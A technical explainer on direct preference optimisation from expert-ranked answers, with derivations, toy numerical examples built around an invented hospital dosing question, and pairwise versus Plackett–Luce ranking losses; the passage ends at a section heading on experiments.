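# Direct preference optimisation from expert-ranked answers: how it works and where it fails in specialist fine-tuning

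## Language models, fine-tuning and expert rankings

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A person reads two or more answers to the same question and judges which is better, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer judged better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that OpenAI credited for much of the success of the first ChatGPT.

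Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning continues to outperform simpler methods such as DPO, though it needs far more infrastructure. Much of its recent growth has come in subjects like mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Hospitals and law firms have many questions that no program can mark, but they have experts who can judge the answers, so DPO on expert judgments is an obvious method for them to try.

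In an invented example, a doctor asks a hospital's AI assistant whether to change a patient's antibiotic dose because her kidneys are working less well than on admission. The developers generate four different answers with the model. Answer A gives the correct reduced dose, explains it and names the blood test to repeat. Answer B gives only the correct dose. Answer C warns that the dose may need to change and recommends calling the pharmacy. Answer D fluently and confidently recommends the usual full dose, which is wrong for this patient. A hospital pharmacist ranks them A > B > C > D. The doctor's question is called the *prompt*, and the four texts are called the *candidate answers*.

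### How a model assigns a probability to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and whatever part of the answer already exists, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners take logarithms and add:

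$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that. The *policy* $\pi$ is the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions; in this case, the action is the answer.

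An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02. An answer of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003 and a log-probability of about −10.5. Long answers therefore have tiny probabilities however good they are, so the raw figure does not measure quality. The log-probability is also a sum over all the tokens, with no extra weight for those that matter most to a clinician. If someone changed only the dose in answer A, the two versions would differ in one or two tokens out of a hundred, and their log-probabilities might be close.

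### What supervised fine-tuning does and cannot do

After its first training on web text, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers correct this with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of those answers. The calculation is the same as in the first training, except that developers usually leave out the prompt's tokens, because the model has to learn to produce answers rather than more questions. In the hospital, pharmacists would write example answers to a set of ward questions, and the developers would train the model on those.

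Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is good at teaching a field's format, vocabulary and general manner, and it is usually the first method people try in a new field. Its weakness is that the data contain only answers to imitate, with none marked as bad. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the SFT objective does not distinguish between important errors, such as inventing a fact, and unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. The objective also rewards the model for putting probability on every example in the data, including the poor ones.

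*ORPO* (2024) reports a pilot study that applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to a model of 350 million parameters, using only the preferred replies from a public collection of paired answers. The log-probabilities of the rejected replies, which were not used in training, rose along with those of the preferred replies, and the rejected replies sometimes ended up more probable. Presumably this happens because two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their wording, so training that makes one more probable also makes the other more probable unless something counteracts it.

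In the other experiment, *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on 6,615 multiple-choice questions with their correct answers. Accuracy rose from 60% to 66%. The correct answers became more probable, but the model still did not separate them sharply from the most tempting wrong ones. Training that included wrong answers as negative examples produced a sharper separation. Neither study used specialist material, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject. In the ward example, it suggests that SFT on answers like A could leave an answer like D quite probable.

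### Why experts rank

One response would be to ask the pharmacists for more and better model answers, but that is expensive. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Lambert likewise suggests that a main reason preference data work is that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Ranking also lets experts apply criteria without spelling them out. A pharmacist can quickly see that A is better than B, but writing a marking scheme that gives the same verdict for every drug and every patient is much harder and may be impossible. And because the candidate answers come from the model itself, the ranking addresses mistakes the model really makes. A pharmacist writing an answer from scratch would have no reason to mention the full dose in D.

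Training on human comparisons gave strong early results. Stiennon and colleagues had people compare summaries of Reddit posts, and trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on the results. Judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained with SFT alone. Differences in summary length accounted for about a third of the advantage of such training in the 6.7-billion-parameter models. Two years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the approach to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

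The judges in both projects were mostly hired contractors, and the tasks were everyday ones. Comparing answers may not stay easy when the subject is hard. To put B above D, the pharmacist has to know or look up the right dose, which is most of the work of answering. Relative judgments have other limits, which depend on how one collects them.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

To train on comparisons, one needs a link between a choice and a number. The usual link is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians also use to rate chess players and sports teams. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

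$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. If B's score were −1, the difference would be 3 and A's chance would be 95%. If the scores were equal, each answer would have a 50% chance. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because the differences stay the same. The formula compares two answers at a time, and the Plackett–Luce model extends it to whole rankings.

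### The older route: a reward model and reinforcement learning

Before DPO, developers used comparisons to improve a language model in three stages. In the standard version, Ouyang and colleagues first carried out SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Next, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine candidate answers for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a *reward model*. This is a language model with its final layer replaced so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Finally, they trained the SFT model further by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. The SFT model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the SFT model's parameters to raise the scores.

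The reward model is trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives a probability to the human choice in each pair. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the reward model scores A one point above B and the pharmacist chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the pharmacist chose B, the loss is 1.31. Lowering the loss over thousands of pairs moves the order of the scores closer to the human order.

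A reward model is only an approximation, however, and reinforcement learning will exploit its mistakes. Lambert lists what can come out when the optimisation runs too far: repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow to an absurd result. So developers add a penalty for straying from where the model began. They keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, the *reference model*, and choose the policy that maximises

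$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ of the policy's answers. The second contains the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's, averaged over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The setting $\beta$ (beta) controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

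A toy example shows the trade-off. The only possible answers are A, B, C and D, with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The reference model gives them probabilities of 10%, 40%, 30% and 20%. A moderate change might bring these to 40%, 40%, 15% and 5%, while an extreme one would give A a probability of 100%.

| Policy | Average reward | KL divergence | Net value, beta = 0.1 | Net value, beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
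| Same as reference | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Moderate change | 1.15 | 0.38 | 1.11 | 0.77 |
| Everything on A | 2.00 | 2.30 | 1.77 | −0.30 |

The extreme policy is the best of the three with the small beta, but with the large beta it is worse than no change, and the moderate policy is best.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable.

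The route works, but developers have to train several models, and during the last stage the policy must keep generating new answers for the reward model to score. DPO keeps the same objective and the same Bradley–Terry assumption, but replaces the last two training stages with one loss applied directly to the policy.

### What the pharmacist's ranking leaves out

Whichever route the developers take, the pharmacist gives them a ranking of the answers, here A, B, C, D from best to worst. This implies that each answer is better than all those ranked below it. Any two of the answers, together with the prompt, form a *preference pair*, in which the higher-ranked answer is *chosen* and the lower-ranked one is *rejected*.

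A ranking does not record how much better one answer is than the next. B ranks below A because of a missing blood test, which the doctor may well order anyway, while the step from C to D is the difference between a cautious non-answer and a wrong dose. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of these gaps from how consistently people choose one kind of answer over another. If every pharmacist prefers A to B and C to D, the two gaps look equally large, although only the wrong dose could injure a patient. Some projects ask their judges how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on an eight-point scale. According to Lambert, they commonly reduce this to a plain choice again before training.

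The ranking also leaves out the expert's reasons. The pharmacist put A first because of the dose and the blood test, but A is also longer than B and contains an explanation. The ranking would look the same if either of those had been the reason, so the model has to learn from many such rankings which features count.

Finally, the developers cannot tell from the order whether A is good enough to use. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternatives, but adds that a model can still learn from such pairs. Rafailov and colleagues state that adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point by hand, shifting their reward model's scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero.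 If the hospital's model had produced four wrong doses, the pharmacist could still have ranked them, and the least dangerous would have entered the training data as the chosen answer.

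## How the loss is derived and what one training step does

The last stage of the reward-model route is to find the policy with the highest reward after the penalty, a problem that has an exact solution in theory. Rafailov and colleagues used that solution to write the reward in terms of the policy, which makes a separate reward model unnecessary. The derivation has four steps, each illustrated by the toy example with answers A, B, C and D.

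### From the objective to the loss

In the older route's objective, the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, just as the reward term is, so both fit inside one bracket:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big]$$

For a fixed reward, one policy is best. To build it, take the reference model's probability for each answer and multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, a factor that grows with the reward. The products do not add up to 1, so divide each of them by their sum, the *partition function* $Z(x)$:

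$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

For any policy $\pi$, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

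In the toy example with beta at 1, the best policy gives A a probability of 34%, B 49%, C 14% and D 3%. Its net value is 0.79, slightly higher than the moderate change's 0.77. With beta at 0.1, the best policy gives A a probability of 99.98%.

Nobody can apply the formula directly to a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ texts of 100 tokens. But one can turn the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

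$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the toy example with beta at 1, the log-ratios of the four answers are 1.21, 0.21, −0.79 and −1.79. Each is below that answer's true reward by 0.79, which is the logarithm of $Z(x)$. The gap is the same for all four because $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. The chance that a chosen answer $y_c$ beats a rejected answer $y_r$ becomes

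$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\Big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula. All that remains is to replace the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, and to adjust it until the formula predicts the experts' choices well. As with the reward model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to those choices:

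$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

An answer's *implicit reward* is beta times its log-ratio. The *margin* is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one.

Computing the loss for a pair takes four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model, and the policy does not have to generate any answers during training. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert points out that developers can cut peak memory by about half by computing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, since that model never changes. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that *proximal policy optimisation*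 (PPO), the usual algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage, needs a "critic" as well as the reward model. The critic is a further model that estimates how well an answer will turn out.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can express any preferences an expert could have, provided the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability. Any set of rewards has an equivalent in log-ratio form that predicts the same preferences and leads to the same best policy. The proof also covers whole rankings, for which there is a version of the loss based on the Plackett–Luce model.

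### One pair and one training step

In a hypothetical example, beta is 0.1 and the pair is (A, D), where A is the right answer and D is a fluent wrong one. Before training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, and both give A a log-probability of −40 and D a log-probability of −35, so D is about 150 times as likely as A. After some training, the policy gives A −38 and D −43.

| Answer | Log-probability at the start | Log-probability later | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
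|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | −40 | −38 | +2 | 0.2 |
| D (rejected) | −35 | −43 | −8 | −0.8 |

When the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, both log-ratios are zero for every pair, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693, the negative logarithm of one half. This is true however good or bad the reference model is. Later, the margin is 1.0, the loss is 0.313, and A is about 150 times as likely as D.

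Training gets there by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest. Each step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. Write $m$ for the margin, and $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the directions that raise the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer fastest. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-m)\,(g_c - g_r)\big]$$

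One term in the inner bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen answer, and the other lowers that of the rejected answer. The reference model's parameters are frozen, so it appears only in the margin. If the two answers open with the same words, the two terms cancel exactly on those words, and the training signal comes from the first difference onwards.

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight equal to the probability that the implicit rewards currently assign to the wrong order. For (A, D) it is 0.5 at the start and 0.269 once the margin has reached 1.0. If the margin were −1.0, with the implicit rewards in the wrong order, the weight would be 0.731. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that the implicit rewards rank in the wrong order than to the others. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weight and found that it could make the model's text degenerate.

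A training step applies the formula to a batch of pairs. In most of their experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs and set the learning rate, which scales each change to the parameters, to one millionth. It would take many such steps to move the log-probabilities as far as they move in the table.

The margin measures a change since the start of training, so it does not show which answer is now more likely. If the policy had moved only to −39 for A and −36 for D, the margin would be 0.2 and the loss would be 0.598, down from 0.693, but D would still be about 20 times as likely as A. The loss can also fall while both answers become less likely, provided D's log-probability falls by more than A's.

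### What beta does

Beta sets how much the probabilities must change to produce a given margin. In the table, the gap between the two log-probabilities shifts by 10 in A's favour, which gives a margin of 1.0 when beta is 0.1. The same margin would require a shift of 2 if beta were 0.5, or 100 if beta were 0.01.

The best margin depends on how the experts' preferences split. If 73% of pharmacists prefer A to D, the average loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of 1.0, whatever the value of beta. The smaller beta is, the further the policy must move from the reference model to reach that margin. This is how DPO keeps the KL penalty of the original objective without a separate penalty term in the loss.

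DPO controls the model's distance from the reference model less directly than reinforcement learning does. In reinforcement learning, developers can measure the KL divergence on fresh answers during the run and adjust the penalty. Lambert describes DPO's distance as static, since it follows from the data and the beta that developers chose beforehand.

Rafailov and colleagues set beta to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Beta values from different projects are not always comparable. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, gives a beta of 5, but its version of DPO averages the log-ratio over an answer's tokens instead of summing it. For a 100-token answer, 5 times the average equals 0.05 times the sum.

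### Why the reference model should write the candidates

In the standard procedure, developers sample two or more answers from the reference model, have people compare them, and train on the comparisons. The invented hospital follows this procedure when its own model generates the four candidates. At the start of training, these candidates are *on-policy*, meaning that the model being trained produced them.

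Suppose a pharmacist wrote an ideal answer by hand and the model gave it a log-probability of −150. Training might raise this by 10, a large improvement in the implicit reward, but the answer would still be so unlikely that the model would never write it. Lowering the probability of a poor answer that the model never writes achieves just as little. When the candidates come from the model, training changes the probability of text that the model does produce.

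Developers who reuse an existing preference dataset often cannot obtain the model that generated its answers. Rafailov and colleagues suggest running SFT on the chosen answers and using the resulting model as the reference. This makes the chosen answers more probable under the reference model and so reduces the mismatch between it and the model that generated the data.

It is less clear how strictly the answers must come from the model being trained. Lambert reports that work on the open model Tülu 3 found a benefit from including some on-policy answers. He also cites later work on "delta learning", which argues that the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers matters more than where they came from. In his example, the chosen answer comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A hospital may not have a much stronger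 model to copy on a specialist question, which is a reason to sample answers from the model being trained.

### When DPO and the reward-model route agree

The derivation shows that DPO and the older route have the same ideal solution, but it depends on several assumptions. The experts' preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and there must be enough comparisons, spread over the relevant answers. The policy must be flexible enough to represent the optimum, and training must find the minimum of the loss. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the two routes are equally good when these conditions hold and the reward model is also flexible enough. No real project fully meets these conditions, and much recent theory deals with the consequences.

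**Some preferences fit no set of scores.** Suppose 73% of pharmacists prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. Under Bradley–Terry, both score gaps are 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2, and 88% should prefer A to C. If the real figure is also 73%, no set of scores fits all three figures, even though the pharmacists' order is consistent. The best-fitting scores predict about 66%, 66% and 80%. Cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, are a more extreme case. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes them to different qualities deciding different comparisons, such as safety in one and brevity in the next.

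Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the misfit by adding up the log-odds around each triangle of answers, which here gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Under Bradley–Terry the sum is always zero. They prove that when it is not zero, under certain conditions, the loss has a floor above the best possible value, and a larger model cannot get below it. The damage may be mild, as in the example, where the compromise scores still put all three answers in the right order. A reward model that gives each answer a single score has the same limitation, so this failure is no reason to prefer the older route.

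Wills and colleagues also show that if the loss is 0.02 above the lowest value any predictor could reach, the share of comparisons in which the policy has shifted towards the expert's choice is at most 20 percentage points below the best possible share. They add that such a shift does not establish that the model's answers have improved.

**The policy may be unable to represent the optimum.** The derivation assumes the policy can set each answer's probability independently. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing one answer's probability changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example where this does harm. Three answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and each starts with a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter, and raising it makes the first answer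 more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely.

If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the parameter because people usually prefer the first, and the best answer loses probability as a side effect. With beta at 2, the probabilities become about 51%, 19% and 31%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.88. This happens even with unlimited, correct data and perfect optimisation. If most comparisons were between the first and second answers, DPO would move the parameter the right way. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would not lower the average reward in either case, because it accounts for the effect on every answer the policy gives.

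The hospital's results can therefore depend on which answers are compared as well as on the verdicts. It is unclear how often this problem affects large models. Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable term to each implicit reward. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. On the law questions, DPO lowered accuracy from 27% to 24%. These results fit the theory, but the extra terms might help for other reasons.

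Shi and colleagues find that the older route does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better, when the policy is too limited but the reward model is not. When the reward model is the weak part, the result is reversed, because the older route optimises a faulty reward. They saw the same pattern in small experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a version of DPO that gathers new comparisons during training. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last part.

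A reward model only has to score a finished answer, but a DPO policy has to turn the same preference into a probability for each token, which depends on how the reference model would probably continue from there. Shi and colleagues prove that this difference can make DPO need more data. In their example, the reward depends on only $k$ of an answer's $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, while a well-designed reward learner's error shrinks in proportion to $(k \log d)/n$. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, DPO would need roughly 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

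The proof covers an artificial task with two-token answers, so that figure should not be applied to real projects. But when Shi and colleagues trained both kinds of model on between 1,000 and 9,000 real preference pairs, the reward model outperformed the other as the data became scarcer. Expert rankings often yield about that many pairs.

In the pair (A, D), the reference model strongly favours the wrong answer, D, giving it a log-probability 5 higher than A's. The ideal policy shifts this gap by the difference in true reward divided by beta. With beta at 0.1, A becomes more likely than D only if its reward is more than 0.5 higher, which under Bradley–Terry means that more than 62% of pharmacists prefer it. With beta at 0.5, more than 92% must prefer it. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states this condition in general form and shows that a policy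 can satisfy DPO's criterion while still favouring rejected answers.

Yang and colleagues also claim that DPO and the older route pursue different objectives whenever the condition fails, which seems too strong. If 60% of pharmacists prefer A, both routes have the same ideal solution, in which D remains about 2.6 times as likely as A. Their argument treats each recorded preference as certain, so a wider margin always lowers the DPO loss. But a reward model trained on certain preferences would also push its scores apart without limit. Either way, when beta is large, a pharmacist's verdict against a very probable error may not be enough to make it less likely than the correct answer.

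Full optimisation is an odd requirement in practice because, with one verdict for each pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Developers usually stop training early instead of seeking the minimum.

### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three everyday writing tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2 Large had to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could check the result exactly. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six pairs from each set. Over 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat PPO even when PPO had access to the true reward.

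The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to ones written by people in 61% of cases, called its *win rate*, and PPO's in 57%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, but they agreed with each other on only 65% of these cases and with GPT-4 on 67%. When the researchers gave both models news articles, which neither had seen in this training, the win rate against the reference summaries was 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

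For dialogue, the researchers trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's public collection of 170,000 conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies GPT-4 preferred to the chosen replies in the data. It did about as well as generating 128 replies and using a reward model to pick the best. The researchers could not properly compare DPO with PPO because they could not get an existing PPO model to do better than the base model.

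These results made DPO popular, but they are weaker evidence about how it compares with reinforcement learning than they first seemed. Shi and colleagues note that the reward model in the 2023 comparison was fairly weak, which favours DPO, and cite larger studies from 2024 in which PPO beat DPO when it had a good reward model. But PPO also lost in 2023 when it used the true reward, which suggests that it was hard to run well too.

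### DPO in 2025 and 2026

According to Lambert, developers took until the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work well, and its use then spread quickly through open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. DPO is now usually one of several training stages. In 2025, the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were trained with it after SFT, on answers that include written reasoning. Liquid AI used it for LFM2 before a final round of reinforcement learning. Lambert judges that DPO will produce a solid model but not the best one.

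The number of preference pairs used for DPO varies widely. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's DPO stage used 260,000 pairs. *Limite 1B* reports a single pass of 140 steps with 128 pairs each, or about 18,000 pairs.

Many developers skip preference training when a program can check the answers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning because every training prompt had an automatic test of correctness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these methods, says that preference training works well for shaping a model's taste but poorly for making its answers correct. This is a serious concern for a hospital, because the pharmacist's ranking is meant to convey both.

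For open-ended questions, reward models remain the main alternative. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses one in its last stage of reinforcement learning so that the policy has less time to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes preference training after SFT as changing how likely the model is to give each kind of answer it can already produce. If none of the hospital model's candidate answers contained the right dose, the model would be unlikely to learn it from their ranking.

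Most of the preferences in current DPO work come from strong AI models, Lambert says, and not from people.

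## Training on a ranking of three or more answers

The DPO loss compares two answers, but the hospital pharmacist ranked four. The developers can split the ranking A > B > C > D into preference pairs and use the ordinary loss, as most projects do, or use a different loss that takes in the whole ranking at once. Tang and Feng (2025) note in *Beyond Pairwise* that Ouyang and colleagues turned each of their rankings into every possible pair, while many academic studies use a reward model to score several answers, then keep only the best and the worst.

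### Cutting a ranking into pairs

The simplest method keeps only the pair (A, D). The pharmacist's verdict on this pair is probably the most reliable in the ranking, because the two answers are furthest apart. But this wastes the time the pharmacist spent on B and C. The training data no longer shows that the blood test makes A better than B, or that C's caution is better than D's wrong dose.

A second option is to keep only the pairs of adjacent answers, (A, B), (B, C) and (C, D). A ranking of $K$ answers gives $K-1$ such pairs, and the rest of the order follows from them. But they are also the closest calls, where the pharmacist is most likely to be mistaken or indifferent. Another drawback is that their effects on the middle answers cancel at first. B is rejected in the first pair and chosen in the second, and every margin starts at zero, so the two pairs have equal weight and opposite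 effects on B. The same happens to C. The first training step is therefore the same as if the developers had used (A, D) alone, and the middle answers affect training only once the margins differ.

The third option is to use all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs that the ranking implies, which is six for four answers and 36 for nine. With four answers, A is chosen three times, B twice and C once, so the middle answers do receive a push from the first step.

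The six pairs from one ranking are not independent judgments, however. Once the pharmacist has put A above B, B above C and C above D, the other three verdicts are fixed. Six independent verdicts could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of these are rankings. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. If the pharmacist overlooked the wrong dose in D and put D first, three of the six pairs would be wrong. A thousand rankings therefore give 6,000 pairs but much less evidence than 6,000 separate verdicts on different prompts. Because pairs from one ranking share answers, developers should set aside whole prompts for testing rather than individual pairs, or the test will contain answers that the model has already seen in training.

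When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all rankings together, their reward model overfitted to the particular answers within a single pass, because each answer came up in several separate updates. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from a ranking in the same step and dividing the loss by the number of pairs. The division also stops long rankings from dominating. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

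### One loss for the whole ranking

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The expert picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on until one remains. In each choice, an answer's chance is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. For a ranking $y_1 > y_2 > \dots > y_K$ this gives

$$P(y_1 > \dots > y_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

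Plackett–Luce DPO puts the implicit rewards into this formula and takes the negative logarithm as the loss. The partition function cancels in every fraction, as it did in the pairwise derivation. With two answers, the result is the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose that after some training the implicit rewards of A, B, C and D are 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

| Choice | Candidates | Probability before training | Probability now |
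|---|---|---|---|
| A is best | A, B, C, D | 0.250 | 0.455 |
| B is next | B, C, D | 0.333 | 0.506 |
| C is next | C, D | 0.500 | 0.622 |
| Whole ranking | | 0.042 | 0.143 |

The loss is 1.94, down from 3.18 when the implicit rewards were all zero and each of the 24 possible rankings was equally likely.

With the same rewards, the six pair losses are 0.474 for each of the three neighbouring pairs, 0.313 for (A, C) and (B, D), and 0.201 for (A, D). They add up to 2.25, which corresponds to a probability of 0.105. This is lower than 0.143 because the pairwise sum treats the verdicts as independent and so gives some probability to the 40 impossible outcomes. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) describes the pairwise sum as a composite likelihood, which multiplies the probabilities of overlapping pieces as if they were separate, and argues that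 it uses the data less efficiently. If experts' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, every pair taken alone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same rewards, so with unlimited data both losses would lead to the same result. Efficiency matters here because expert rankings are scarce.

The losses also weight the answers differently. The next table gives the weights at the first training step, when all implicit rewards are zero. Each figure is the weight on the direction that raises that answer's log-probability, before multiplying by beta.

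| Training signal | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Neighbouring pairs | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| All six pairs | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Plackett–Luce | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

Training on the six pairs raises the higher-ranked answers as strongly as it lowers the lower-ranked ones. The Plackett–Luce loss lowers D more strongly than it raises A, because D is rejected in all three choices while A appears in only one.

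Scoring the four answers together takes eight log-probabilities, four from the policy and four from the reference model. Scoring them as six separate pairs takes 24. But all the answers to a prompt must be processed together, so fewer prompts fit in a batch. In one of Tang and Feng's comparisons, training took 2.3 hours with pairs and 3.5 hours with lists of five.

A Plackett–Luce loss treats the complete order as correct, including places in the middle that the expert may have filled almost at random. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a version that allows for uncertainty in the ranking. The Plackett–Luce model also assumes that the relative chances of two answers do not depend on the other answers on the list, but a pharmacist who has just read the dangerous answer D might value C's caution more than one who has not.

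### How the losses compare in experiments

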